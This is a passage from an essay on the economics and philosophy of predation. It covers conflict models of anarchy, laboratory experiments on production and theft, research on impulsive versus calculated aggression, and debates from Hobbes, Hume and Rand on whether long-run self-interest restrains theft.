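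Skaperdas contrasts this with the textbook model of exchange, in which the person who contributes more also earns more. He argues that the reverse has been common, citing knights and lords who consumed more than the peasants beneath them, and Vikings, Venetians and other long-distance traders who were warriors first. These examples are consistent with his model but do not test it, because lords may simply have been good at violence, regardless of what they could have earned by farming.

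Xena can get the larger share and still be worse off than she would be under secure property. If Robinson is only twice as productive as she is, her larger share is 88 meals, fewer than the 100 she would have if property were secure. With these formulas, she gains from disorder only if he is more than about 2.3 times as productive as she is. Below that level both of them lose, so both have a reason to want property made secure.

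Above it, Xena has no reason to consent. Hobbes's contract appeals to people because they all do badly in the state of nature, but in the table Xena would lose 67 meals by joining. Robinson could try to buy her agreement. If he gave her 200 meals to disarm, he would keep 300, and both would be better off. But once she has disarmed, he has no selfish reason to keep paying, and if she keeps her arms to make him pay, she can use them to demand more. Skaperdas suggests that the two might instead settle on a hierarchy, in which Robinson recognises Xena as his lord and gives her the larger share, and both save food by spending less on arms. But Skaperdas doubts that such rulers generally make their subjects better off than anarchy would.

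Insecure property also weakens the incentive to become more productive. Suppose the two start as equals and Robinson then invents a net that raises his catch from one meal a day to four. Total consumption rises from 100 meals to 250, but Xena gets 117 of the extra 150 and Robinson gets 33. If he has to give up the equivalent of 40 meals to make the net, he will not make it, although under secure property it would have been worth 300 meals to him. Skaperdas cites a model by Gonzalez in which people turn down a better technique even when it is free, because it would weaken them against their rivals. His possible example is the water mill, which the Romans had by the first century AD but which did not come into general use until the eleventh. That delay could have many causes, so it is weak evidence for the model.

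### The paradox of power and the breakdown of anarchy

Skaperdas built on earlier models. The economist Trygve Haavelmo published a framework in 1954 that allowed for both production and appropriation, but other economists almost completely ignored it. Bush and Mayer's "natural equilibrium" followed twenty years later.

Hirshleifer used a more general form of Tullock's formula, in which a side's share is *g*₁ᵐ / (*g*₁ᵐ + *g*₂ᵐ). The exponent *m*, the decisiveness of conflict, sets how much a lead in arms increases a side's share. When *m* is 1, a side with 60 days of arms against the other's 40 gets 60 per cent, as before. When *m* is 4, it gets 84 per cent. When *m* is 0, arms make no difference and each side gets half.

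He used this to explain what he called the paradox of power, that poorer or weaker contenders often improve their position even though the rich might be expected to use their wealth to win conflicts and grow richer still. Small nations have defeated large ones, and democracies tax the rich to pay for benefits to the poor. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) explains that a poorer contender has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into the conflict. The richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

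Both outcomes appear if Robinson has 150 days of work, Xena has 50, and each can produce one meal a day. When *m* is 1, each spends 50 days on arms, which is all of Xena's time but only a third of Robinson's. He produces 100 meals and they get 50 each, so she has caught up with him. When *m* is 4, she again spends all her time on arms, but he now spends about 70 days. He gets about 63 of the 80 meals he produces, and she gets 17. His advantage has grown from three to one in days to nearly four to one in meals, because Xena has no more days to spend on matching his arms.

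Decisiveness also affects whether anarchy can last. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) treats anarchy as a spontaneous order rather than chaos, since people settle into stable amounts of work and fighting without anyone directing them. He argues that this order is fragile and survives only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting brings smaller and smaller returns, and if incomes stay above the minimum people need to survive.

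The two conditions are connected. If two equally productive people have 100 days each, each consumes 100 / (1 + *m*) meals. That is 50 meals when *m* is 1 but only 20 when *m* is 4, because a lead in arms is then worth so much that each person spends 80 days trying to get one. If a person needs 30 meals to live, the second island cannot go on as it is. High decisiveness is dangerous even when food is plentiful, because whoever gets slightly ahead takes nearly everything and can use it to get further ahead. Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy then dissolves either into "amorphy", a condition with no order at all, or into something more organised, such as a hierarchy.

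### Testing the models with real people

Economists began to test these models in laboratories in the late 1990s, usually with students who kept the money they won. The first test, reported in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith 1998), involved 279 people in 24 sessions. Each player in a pair divided an endowment between production, which increased the pair's total, and fighting, which determined how the total was split. The researchers varied how unequal the endowments were, set decisiveness at 1 or 4, and had people either keep the same partner throughout or change partners.

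People mostly behaved as the theory predicts for maximisers. They fought more when decisiveness was high, and poorer players generally caught up when the model predicted they would. But they fought somewhat less than the equilibrium amount. The gap was larger between fixed partners, and by the sixteenth round it was larger than over the whole session. Durham and colleagues interpret this as people learning to cooperate.

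Part of the gap may reflect players' mistakes. In some versions, the equilibrium required poorer players to put everything they had into fighting. Abbink's *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict* repeats the original researchers' warning that any mistake in those versions could only reduce fighting, so a confused player would look the same as a peaceable one. Mistakes cannot explain why fixed partners fought less than changing ones, though, since people in both groups could make them.

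Abbink also describes a 2001 experiment by Carter and Anderton in which only one player's output was open to theft. That player first chose how much to spend on defence, and the other then chose how much to spend on attack. More than half of all choices matched the prediction exactly, rising to over two thirds in the final rounds, and attackers chose their best reply 86 per cent of the time. When attack was weak relative to defence, the prediction was no predation, in line with the taking rule.

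Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, used groups of ten because pairs represent a society poorly. In each of 30 rounds, every player chose to be a producer or a predator. Predators spent all their time taking, while producers divided theirs between producing and defending. The instructions used neutral labels ("Type A" and "Type B"), so players did not have to think of themselves as thieves.

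Duffy and Kim made theft very effective. Their formula made producing pay better than predation only if producers spent more than about 77 per cent of their time on defence. Players chose their defence time in steps of 10 per cent. In equilibrium, seven predators would each earn $0.60 a round, and three producers would each earn $0.41 while spending 70 per cent of their time on defence. If everyone had produced without needing to defend anything, each would have earned $6 a round.

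The groups came fairly close to this equilibrium. Over the last ten rounds, they averaged slightly more than seven predators. Producers spent only 56 per cent of their time on defence, and in one of the three sessions only 29 per cent. In two rounds of that session, all ten players chose to be predators, so there was nothing to take. Even so, players across the three sessions averaged $28.60, well above the roughly $21 they would have earned from the equilibrium choices, because producers put the time they did not spend on defence into production.

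In the last ten rounds of the first session, five players always chose predation, one always chose production, and the other four switched between them. The constant producer spent about 90 per cent of his time on defence, enough to raise the average for all producers to the predicted 70 per cent. The session that collapsed had no such player. Duffy and Kim suggest that anarchy is likely to break down when a group has no core of people who keep producing, or when its members do not see how much defence they need.

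Ten producers could end predation if they all spent 80 per cent of their time on defence. But once the predators have gone, each producer would rather defend less and produce more, and when enough do so, predation becomes profitable again. In three further sessions, Duffy and Kim added an eleventh player who fixed the amount of defence for all producers at the start of each round. This "government agent" earned the same as a producer. In the last ten rounds, the agents set defence at 79 per cent on average, and the average number of predators fell to 0.57. All three agents at some point tried lowering defence to 70 per cent, hoping that people would go on producing anyway. Each time, between four and eight players turned to predation.

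This is good evidence that a binding rule can help even when people remain as self-interested as before. The improvement was limited, since four fifths of everyone's time still went into defence and the equilibrium income was $1.20 a round, not $6. Duffy and Kim also designed the experiment so that nobody could disobey the agent's orders and the agent had a reason to protect producers instead of robbing them, conditions that real governments have to establish for themselves.

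### Anarchies with fewer rules

Most of these experiments fix who moves when and what each person may do. In an experiment reported by Powell and Wilson in 2008 and also described by Abbink, six people could act at any moment. They first earned money in a quiz, then could keep it or spend some of it on attack or defence. Anyone could attack anyone else, and the attacker's chance of winning the victim's money depended on how much each had spent.

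The groups ended with between 14 and 71 per cent of the money they could have had. Some learned to leave each other alone, while others got worse over time. People took much less in List's dictator game when the money had been earned, even though the victim could not strike back, but earning the money did not reliably protect anyone in Powell and Wilson's groups. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results differed. Perhaps distrust, which Hobbes called "diffidence", led some people to attack first.

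The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people in anarchy would form protective associations, which would gradually merge into something like a state. *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012) describes an experiment that tested this idea by letting people pool their resources for plunder or protection. Forming groups did not increase cooperation and may have made the conflict worse. An alliance that protects its members can also rob outsiders more effectively, as the crew of the *Royal Rover* did.

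Other groups have made peace on their own. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues tested the kind of game that Hirshleifer and Skaperdas had modelled and found that people put much less into taking from each other when they met repeatedly, because some groups stopped fighting altogether. These groups often fought heavily at first, and they stopped only after players had taken costly steps to show that they wanted peace. When people met only once, fighting could also fall if losers were able to destroy what they had before the winner took it, because winning was then worth less.

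People who avoid violence may still put resources into arms. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) had people build up weapons that could remove a rival's ability to strike. A balance of power kept the peace, and trade that benefited both sides made a confrontation less likely, but trade did not necessarily prevent an arms race. Similarly, Robinson and Xena can avoid fighting for years and still spend half their time preparing for it.

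Unequal power can also destroy existing cooperation. *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality* (Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people created benefits by cooperating, and a contest for political power then determined how those benefits were divided. Cooperation quickly broke down when the current holder of power had an advantage in the next contest. Robinson faces a similar problem with the net, because much of what he adds by working harder goes to someone else.

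### What the lower levels of fighting mean

Like the wallet study, these findings don't contradict the conditional claim about maximisers, but they matter more if the model is supposed to describe human groups. The model has predicted well how behaviour changes with incentives, since people fight more when a lead in arms is worth more and steal less when they see that they won't gain from it. It is less reliable at predicting amounts. Fixed partners in particular tend to waste less than the model implies, so the 50 meals that Robinson and Xena lose are more useful for showing that their incentives lead to waste than for predicting how much real people would waste.

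But people sometimes fight more than theory predicts. In the contests that Tullock studied, competitors spend money to win a prize of fixed size, such as a monopoly from the government. Under his simplest formula, two players who each maximise their own earnings would spend $25 each to compete for a $100 prize. Abbink reports that people in experiments regularly spend substantially more. Unlike fighting on Robinson and Xena's island, spending on these contests does not shrink the prize, so a player who holds back saves only his own money. The prediction already accounts for this difference, so it cannot explain the extra spending. Abbink suggests that people want more from winning than the prize itself, and he cites an explanation based on spite. If that is right, some people in these experiments would have fought less if they had thought only of their own earnings.

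## Impulsive and calculating predation

In the models of anarchy, people weigh what they would gain by taking against what they would lose, but many real thieves and attackers don't. A man who punches a stranger over a spilled drink may lose his job and spend the night in a cell, and he would probably have walked away if he had thought about either. The argument about unconstrained self-interest concerns people who have thought about the consequences and still expect to gain more than they lose.

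Impulsive predation means taking or attacking on the spur of the moment, with little thought for later consequences. Calculating predation means taking only when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, including later consequences. A maximiser who follows the taking rule is a calculating predator by definition. The distinction matters for restraint because the threat of prison next year can deter only someone who thinks that far ahead.

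### Planning and motive

Psychologists have divided aggression along similar lines for more than half a century, under several pairs of names. Ramirez (2009), in *Some dychotomous classifications of aggression according to its function*, compares three pairs. Hostile aggression is an angry act meant to hurt someone, whereas instrumental aggression uses harm as a means to something else, as when a hit man kills for money. Reactive aggression is a response to a threat or provocation, whereas proactive aggression is aimed at a reward. The last pair, impulsive and premeditated, depends on whether the person planned the act. Ramirez found that questionnaire scores for hostile, reactive and impulsive aggression correlate with one another, as do those for instrumental, proactive and premeditated aggression, and he recommended merging some of the questionnaires.

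Whether a person planned an act is a separate question from whether they wanted to gain something or respond to a provocation. According to *A tool for investigating the differential functions of aggressive behavior*, the psychologist Richard Howard criticised the reactive and proactive categories for combining the two questions. His own scheme, set out in *Personality disorders and violence*, separates them and so has four types of violence. *To troll or not to troll* explains that Runions and colleagues later applied the scheme to online aggression and named the types rage, revenge, reward and recreation.

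| Act | Planned? | Gain or provocation? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A punch in a bar after an insult | No | Provocation | Rage |
| A handbag snatched from a café chair | No | Gain | Recreation |
| An investment fraud prepared over two years | Yes | Gain | Reward |
| A killing plotted for months to avenge a brother | Yes | Provocation | Revenge |

The bar fight and the fraud fit the older pairs well, since the fight is unplanned and angry, and the fraud is planned and aims at money. The other two acts do not fit. The bag snatcher has no plan, but he wants money and has no quarrel with the owner. The avenger plans carefully, but he is answering a wrong. ("Recreation" is a poor name for the snatched handbag. Howard had in mind people who enjoy making others suffer, and this thief may only want cash.)

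An act is calculating in the sense used here if the person would have held back had he stood to lose more than he gained, which the answers to both questions do not settle. A practised thief can size up an unattended handbag in two seconds, but his unplanned theft is still calculating because he would leave the bag alone if a policeman were standing at the counter. An avenger may spend months working out how to kill his enemy without asking whether it is worth life in prison. He has calculated the means but not whether to act. A maximiser would take revenge only for some future benefit, such as a reputation that keeps other enemies away.

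The bar fight and the killing are also borderline cases of predation, because the attacker acquires nothing that the victim had. Research on aggression covers such attacks but often leaves out fraud. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders*, a survey of expert opinion, counts robbery as an aggressive offence but excludes fraud as non-aggressive. The evidence on aggression therefore covers only part of predation and probably misses much of the most carefully calculated part.

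### The biological case for two types

*Two types of aggression in human evolution*, by the anthropologist Richard Wrangham (2017), makes the best-known case that reactive and proactive aggression differ in kind, citing differences in their triggers, expression, neural pathways, development and function. A threat or frustration sets off reactive aggression. According to *Neurobiology of Aggressive Behavior*, it comes with anger and a sudden rise in bodily arousal, and its only goal is to get rid of whatever provoked it. A proactive aggressor stays focused on one target, often feels little emotion and expects some reward.

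Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that reactive and proactive aggression use the same parts of the brain, but with different wiring between them. He infers that natural selection can change one type without changing the other. Breeders can produce rats with unusually high proactive aggression and low reactive aggression, a combination that he thinks also evolved in humans. In *The evolution of human aggression*, he told Abraham that the two pathways are physically connected in cats, and that during one type of aggression the connections carry signals that inhibit the other.

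This animal evidence may not apply to crime. A cat's planned attacks are mostly hunting, which has little in common with forging an invoice. The findings make it plausible that sudden rage and planned assault have different causes in people too, but they are weak evidence about theft and fraud.

Wrangham also holds that humans share a high tendency towards proactive aggression with chimpanzees but not with bonobos, and that their low tendency towards reactive aggression makes them more like bonobos. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) estimates that aggressive conflict is between a hundred and a thousand times rarer within human groups than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. An earlier comparison with chimpanzees gave the same range but covered only one human population, a group of recently settled hunter-gatherers, so the exact size of the gap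 is uncertain.

Wrangham reviews nine hypotheses for why humans became less hot-tempered and prefers one based on language. In most primate groups with a top male, he wins his position by beating the others one at a time. Once humans could talk, weaker males could secretly agree to kill the top male together, at little risk to themselves. Among mobile hunter-gatherers today, coalitions of men still execute would-be despots when milder measures fail. Wrangham thinks such killings began more than 300,000 years ago, and that violent-tempered men left fewer descendants as a result. He concedes the hypothesis is hard to test, partly because nobody knows when language became good enough for plotting.

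If he is right, calculated violence by groups was an early external restraint on impulsive violence by individuals, and over many generations it also changed people's temperaments. It would have done much less against calculating predation, because men who can plot the safe killing of a bully can also plot a raid on their neighbours. According to *Honor in the Wild*, Wrangham's book *The Goodness Paradox* takes a similar view, that the evolution of self-control reduced reactive aggression but increased the human capacity for proactive aggression.

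New evidence has weakened the contrast between chimpanzees and bonobos. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, observed 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos in 22 zoo groups and recorded 3,243 acts of aggression. They found no overall difference between the species, even when they counted only physical contact such as hitting and biting. Groups within each species differed widely. Two of the three most aggressive groups were bonobos, as were two of the three least aggressive. Results from the wild are mixed. In one study, male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were about three times as aggressive as male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. Another study, of different groups, found more physical aggression among the chimpanzees.

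These results count against the idea that bonobos evolved to be generally gentler than chimpanzees, which Wrangham uses as a parallel for human evolution. They do little to weaken his claim about humans, since he says that humans fight less within their groups than either species. Bryon and colleagues did not separate reactive from proactive aggression. Zoo groups also cannot attack their neighbours, and observers have seen coalitions kill members of their own group only among chimpanzees. The study therefore provides little evidence about planned violence, in which Wrangham thinks humans and chimpanzees are alike.

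### Whether people and acts divide in two

A biological difference between two types of aggression would not be enough to sort people, or even single acts, into two groups. Babcock, Tharp and colleagues (2014) reviewed the evidence in *Similarities and differences in impulsive/premeditated and reactive/proactive bimodal classifications of aggression*. In an earlier study, members of the same team had given young adults two common questionnaires, one that classes aggression as impulsive or premeditated and one that classes it as reactive or proactive. Only 38 per cent of participants got matching labels (impulsive and reactive, or premeditated and proactive), though nearly everyone should have if both questionnaires measured the same thing. When the researchers looked for natural clusters in the answers, they found six groups instead of two.

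The wording of the questionnaires explains some of the mismatch. The premeditated scale includes items about planning and revenge, while the proactive scale has neither but includes items about using violence "to win a game" or "to be cool". A man who plots for months to avenge his brother would therefore score as premeditated but not proactive, which is the distinction Howard's scheme was meant to capture.

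Babcock and colleagues then compared earlier findings on each type. Reactive and impulsive aggression matched fairly well, since both are linked to poor attention, depression, trouble controlling emotions and difficulty getting on with others. Proactive and premeditated aggression matched less well. Proactively aggressive children are often popular and good at leading others, while premeditated aggression in adults is consistently linked to social problems. The team disagreed with Ramirez and concluded that the two pairs of terms are not interchangeable. They acknowledge that age may explain part of the difference, because researchers have mostly used the reactive and proactive scales with children and the impulsive and premeditated scales with adults.

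The psychologists Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson had gone further in 2001, writing that it was "time to pull the life-support plug" on the whole division. They were attacking the hostile and instrumental pair, but their main objection, that real acts often mix motives, applies to all three. They called much aggression "warm" rather than hot or cold. A man might hit someone who insulted him and then take his wallet, or a mugger might use more force than he needs because the victim laughed at him.

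The same people also tend to commit both kinds of aggression. Babcock and colleagues cite several studies that found correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between reactive and proactive aggression, where 1 would mean that the two scores always rise and fall together. But Ramirez cites a study by Todd Little and colleagues that found almost no correlation (−0.10). This range suggests that the result depends heavily on how researchers measure aggression. Purely proactive offenders seem to be rare, at least outside prisons and hospitals. Babcock and colleagues note that most people who use planned violence against a partner also lash out in anger.

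Defenders of the division reply that the types still have different causes and call for different treatment. Anger management and antipsychotic drugs tend to work better for impulsively violent offenders than for premeditated ones. Premeditated offenders may benefit more from therapy that challenges how they think about violence, and they are more likely to reoffend. *Relations among appetitive aggression, post-traumatic stress and motives for demobilization*, a study of former fighters in Colombia, also cites meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, as confirming that human aggression has two sides. A compromise is to score each person or act on both types, which Babcock and colleagues suggest may describe people better than a single label.

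Bushman and Anderson's objection weakens the labels more than the argument about self-interest. That argument rests on how far people respond to the likely consequences for themselves, and someone with mixed motives can still respond to them. A mugger who is both greedy and angry may stay at home if he knows that two guards are patrolling the street, and his anger matters to the argument only if it would make him attack in front of them.

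### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse and a readiness to manipulate people, often with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Someone who feels neither guilt nor sympathy lacks the main internal restraints on predation. If any real people resemble the argument's maximiser, psychopathic offenders seem the most likely to, so one would expect their violence to be mostly calculated.

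Some of the research that Babcock and colleagues reviewed supports this. Children and teenagers with psychopathic traits score higher on proactive aggression, and among men who were violent to their partners, those whom researchers coded as proactive were more likely to meet the criteria for psychopathy. The pattern is less clear for women. One study found that domestically violent men who planned their attacks differed in psychopathic traits from those who attacked impulsively, but a similar study of women found no such difference.

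However, in a 2014 meta-analysis, Julie Blais, Elizabeth Solodukhin and Adelle Forth found that psychopathy has a moderate relationship with both instrumental and reactive violence. The review by Babcock and colleagues also includes a study in which teenagers with more psychopathic traits committed more reactive aggression.

People with many psychopathic traits are therefore poor examples of the maximiser. They may care as little about their victims as a maximiser does, but many also lose their tempers and act against their own interests. This is less surprising given that psychopathy is defined by both cold, manipulative traits and impulsive ones. A person could be cold without being impulsive, and would then be closer to the maximiser. Such people are probably harder to study because they get into less trouble.

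In one study, researchers taught people to expect a punishment after a signal and measured how much the signal made them sweat. Among men, a weak response was the most important predictor of proactive aggression. Perhaps these men fear punishment less than others do, so the same threat restrains them less. A maximiser can take a penalty into account without feeling fear, but a person who relies on fear to warn him of danger may overlook the penalty when he feels little.

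### Self-control and offending

In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), the criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argued that low self-control is the main personal cause of crime. They described most crimes as easy acts that take little planning and bring a small, immediate reward, with bad consequences for the offender coming later. This description fits impulsive predation much better than it fits a calculated crime such as a two-year investment fraud.

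David Åkerlund and colleagues tested the link with patience more directly in *Time discounting and criminal behavior* (2016). They compared Swedish 13-year-olds' survey answers about their willingness to wait for a larger reward with 18 years of criminal records. The impatient children were more likely to commit crimes later, though the relationship was about a third as strong as the one between intelligence and crime. The taking rule predicts this result if penalties come after gains, but the study does not prove that impatience causes crime, because impatient children may differ from patient ones in other ways.

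People with low self-control also commit planned acts. Babcock and colleagues found that people who score high on premeditated or proactive aggression also tend to score high on a standard scale of impulsiveness. Someone can plan an attack this evening and still give almost no thought to next year. *The relationship between emotional impulsivity (Urgency), aggression, and symptom dimensions* discusses a related finding that people who act rashly when upset are more prone to both sudden aggression and premeditated revenge. It attributes this to the bad feelings that accompany such rashness and lie behind both kinds of aggression.

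People who plan their aggression do not necessarily judge better than people who act on impulse. Planners tend to overestimate their own power and underestimate what will happen to them afterwards, according to *Psychosocial Correlates of Reactive and Proactive Aggression among Protesters*, a study of the protest movement in Hong Kong. Reactive aggressors usually make an earlier mistake, when they read hostility into what somebody else did. A rational maximiser can also misjudge risks, but its errors need not all favour attacking.

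Parental supervision seems to restrain planned aggression, as one would expect if aggressors weigh the consequences. In a longitudinal study that Babcock and colleagues describe, proactive aggression at 13 predicted violence at 16 and 17 among boys whose parents supervised them little or moderately, but not among boys whose parents supervised them closely. Close supervision acts as an external restraint by raising the chance of discovery, although parents who supervise their sons closely may also teach them more self-control.

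### What patience changes

A delayed penalty is more likely to deter a patient thief than an impatient one. Suppose that a theft brings 100 now and that a thief who gets caught pays a penalty of 500 one period later. For simplicity, assume that the theft takes no effort and does not affect future dealings. If the risk of capture is 30 per cent, the expected penalty is 150. An impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values this penalty at 75 today, which is less than the gain of 100, so it steals. A patient agent with a factor of 0.95 values it at 142.5 and does not steal.

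| Risk of capture | Cost today at a factor of 0.5 | Cost today at a factor of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75: steals | 142.5: does not steal |
| 5% | 12.5: steals | 23.75: steals |

At a risk of 5 per cent, both agents steal. The patient one gives almost full weight to the penalty but still expects to gain more than 76. The impatient agent steals whenever the risk is below 40 per cent, and the patient agent whenever it is below about 21 per cent. Patience prevents the thefts between those two levels, all of which lose the thief more on average than they bring in, but it does not prevent the well-judged thefts below 21 per cent.

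This also affects who ends up in studies of offenders. Suppose both agents have five such chances to steal, with risks of 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 per cent. The impatient agent takes the first four and the patient agent takes the first two. Adding up the risks, the impatient agent can expect to get caught 0.8 times and the patient one 0.2 times. The impatient agent therefore commits twice as many thefts but gets caught four times as often. Impatient thieves will be overrepresented among prisoners as a result, and researchers who study prisoners may conclude that theft is more impulsive than it is.

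The discount factor describes only part of impulsiveness. The agent with a factor of 0.5 cares little about the future, but it still works out the odds and does what it thinks best. A man who snatches a bag without thinking works out nothing, and he may regret it a minute later. Overconfidence is a different problem, which calls for better information rather than more patience. A patient agent that believes the risk is 5 per cent when it is really 30 per cent expects a loss of 23.75 and steals, although its true expected loss is 142.5.

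Patience can also lead an agent into predation that an impatient one would never attempt. Suppose a swindler has to spend 100 now to build a false reputation, and can collect 400 from his victims four periods later. At a discount factor of 0.5, the 400 is worth only 25 today, so an impatient swindler does not try. At a factor of 0.95, it is worth about 326. Even with a 10 per cent chance of a 500 penalty one period after he collects, which has a present cost of about 39, the patient swindler comes out about 187 ahead. If a town's residents all became more patient, it might therefore have fewer snatched handbags but more frauds that take years to prepare. Philosophers use the term "prudent predator" for someone who takes only when it is safe and profitable, and they disagree about whether such a person would be better off than an honest one.

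## Whether long-run self-interest is restraint enough

Many defenders of self-interest think a far-sighted egoist will stay honest without a conscience or police to restrain him, because he can see that theft and fraud would do him more harm than good in the long run. Hobbes made one of the earliest attempts to prove this in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, where he argues with a character he calls the Foole.

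### Hobbes's Foole

Hobbes's Foole takes his name from a psalm, as Springborg (2010) points out in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*. The psalm's fool says in his heart that there is no God, and Hobbes's says in his that "there is no such thing as justice". The Foole accepts that people make agreements and that breaking them is called "injustice", but he asks why anyone should keep an agreement when breaking it would serve him better. He argues that because each person has to look after his own survival and contentment, an act that benefits him cannot be against reason. In his boldest example, a man gains a kingdom by injustice and is then so powerful that nobody can hurt him for it. *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* (2010) observes that the Foole is using Hobbes's own principle of self-interest, so Hobbes has to answer him on those terms.

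Hobbes considers only agreements in which the other side has already done its part, or in which some power would force it to. He first replies that an act that will probably destroy the person who does it does not become wise because it happens to benefit him. For example, someone who crosses thin ice to save ten minutes has chosen badly even if he reaches the other bank.

The second reply is about allies, or "confederates". In the state of nature, nobody can survive by his own strength and wit alone, so everyone depends on a group for defence. If a man thinks it reasonable to cheat his helpers, a group will accept or keep him only if it doesn't realise this. He cannot sensibly rely on that mistake, because he will die if the group throws him out.

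This makes the end of future dealings the largest loss in the taking rule. Suppose a member of a small band could steal a month's supply of grain, but would lose the equivalent of 100 months' food if he were caught and expelled. Even a 2 per cent chance of discovery gives him an expected loss of two months' food, so he leaves the grain alone. If the chance is half a per cent, the expected loss falls to half a month's food and he takes it.

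Hobbes's reply is therefore strongest where people depend on a few companions who know them well, and weaker in a city, where a cheat can survive losing old partners and find new ones. It is also much weaker against a Foole who keeps quiet about his principle than against one who announces it, a distinction the political theorist Kinch Hoekstra drew in 1997. Hobbes says that a man who breaks his agreement thereby "declares" that he thinks it reasonable to do so, but someone who breaks it in secret makes no such declaration. Hobbes can only answer that nobody should count on going undetected. That is good advice for people who overrate their own cunning, but some people have good evidence about the risk, such as a clerk who knows that the auditor never checks receipts below $50.

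Hobbes replies that a rebel who tries to seize a kingdom cannot reasonably expect to win, and that if he does win, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way. The second point identifies a real danger, but neither applies to a rebel who is likely to win and can get rid of his rivals afterwards.

### Hume's sensible knave

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume described a cleverer version of the quiet Foole. His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but thinks the rule has many exceptions and that the wisest man follows the rule and profits from the exceptions. A restaurant owner might pay his suppliers on time and treat his regulars fairly, but add a false charge to the bills of tourists leaving on the evening ferry.

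Hume admitted that a man who thinks this reasoning needs an answer will probably not find one that convinces him. If his heart does not rebel against the knave's maxims, he has lost a strong motive for virtue. Hume then argued that the knave gives up things an honest person enjoys, including peace of mind and satisfaction with one's own integrity. He added that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation and in secret often give in to a larger temptation and ruin their reputations.

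The first part of this answer appeals to an internal restraint, which a maximiser lacks. The second describes weakness of will, which a maximiser by definition does not have. That description is still a useful warning to actual people, who may start by adding one false charge a month and end by adding one to every bill.

### The prudent predator

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand is probably the best-known modern defender of the view that self-interest requires honesty. Her philosophy, Objectivism, includes a form of ethical egoism. New Ideal's *Can Selfishness Be a Moral Ideal?* describes the "rational selfishness" she recommended as pursuing what sustains and enriches one's own life over its whole course, by one's own judgement and productive effort. She thought it followed from this egoism that nobody may ever start using force against anyone else, and she also counted fraud as a violation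 of rights.

The economist David Friedman argues in *Objectivism* that long-run self-interest is not restraint enough. Ayn Rand wrote that cash is not a value to someone who gets it by fraud. Friedman replies that it buys just as much food and medical care as honest money. Rand also wrote that a swindler has to dread the intelligence of his victims. Friedman accepts this but points out that opportunities for fraud differ in how likely the victim is to notice and how well he can hit back. He says her argument therefore supports being "prudent in one's dishonesty" rather than always being honest. He concludes that a self-interested person in a reasonably functional society should be what he calls a prudent predator, who usually respects other people's rights but violates them on the perhaps rare occasions when he gains by it.

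Friedman also applies the idea to government. Rand wanted a minimal state but rejected compulsory taxes as a use of force. The libertarian writer Roy Childs argued in a letter to her that a state that forcibly shuts down its competitors also initiates force, so a consistent Objectivist has to be an anarchist. Friedman suggests, as a heresy, that an Objectivist could defend the state as prudent predation, since its violations of rights might serve everyone's long-run interest. He does not base his own ethics on self-interest and would disapprove of some prudent predation.

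Rand called looters "parasites incapable of survival" because they depend on the people who produce. The philosopher Michael Huemer, who also wrote *Egoism and Prudent Predation* (2004), examines this claim in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*. He compares looters to a tribe that lives by hunting buffalo. The tribe depends on the buffalo, but hunting is still a good way to live as long as there will be more buffalo. He then asks what "incapable of survival" could mean. Looters do not die as soon as they start looting, and everyone dies eventually. Looters might live shorter lives on average, but the only evidence Rand gave was to point to "any criminal or any dictatorship".

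Some dictators live to old age, as Stalin did to 74 and Mao to 82. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) makes a similar point about dictators who stayed alive through terror and bribery. It accepts Rand's argument that nobody would last long if most people preyed on each other, but that argument does not show that a few predators cannot live off a society of producers. Many other dictators and criminals have died young, so predation may well be a bad career on average. Even so, a prudent predator could still gain by earning an honest living and stealing only when the odds are unusually good.

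Objectivists have two main replies, which Rand did not clearly separate. The first is that dishonesty damages the dishonest person's mind. He gets caught or lives in fear of it, and he has to keep up his pretences and hide the truth even from himself, so he loses his self-esteem. The Stanford entry notes that this is true only for the most part. Some people forget what they did or forgive themselves easily. Even real psychological harm may be smaller than the gain, and a thief might think a stolen fortune worth ten years of mild unease.

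The second reply is that integrity is part of a happy life as well as a means to one. On this view, whatever a person gains by giving up integrity only imitates a real good, so there is no profit to weigh against the loss. The philosopher Roderick Long recommended this view but doubted that Rand held it. He warned that if virtue is whatever serves self-interest, and self-interest is only material gain, then regularly mugging one's neighbour would be virtuous. The Objective Standard's *Virtue and the Realization of Human Life* (2010) replies that Long distinguishes too sharply between a means to an end and a part of that end.

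This second reply is much harder to refute with examples of happy thieves, because on this view they are not really happy. But it changes what counts as the agent's own good, as Socrates did in his answer to Glaucon. Rand said that the good is the life "proper to a rational being". Huemer objects that she never gives an independent test of what is proper, so she cannot rule out theft without assuming what she has to prove. And an agent that values its own integrity is kept honest by that internal restraint rather than by foresight.

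Neera Badhwar, a philosopher who admires much of Rand's ethics, concedes in Cato Unbound's *Yes We Can Get Along We Can Even Agree Quite Bit* (2010) that prudent free-riding is one way of reasoning well to survive. Most Objectivists deny that the interests of rational people ever conflict. Huemer writes in Cato Unbound's *Why Ayn Rand?* (2010) that it would be wonderful if someone could prove that they never do, but that arguments for this are hard to find.

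### What repeated dealings can enforce

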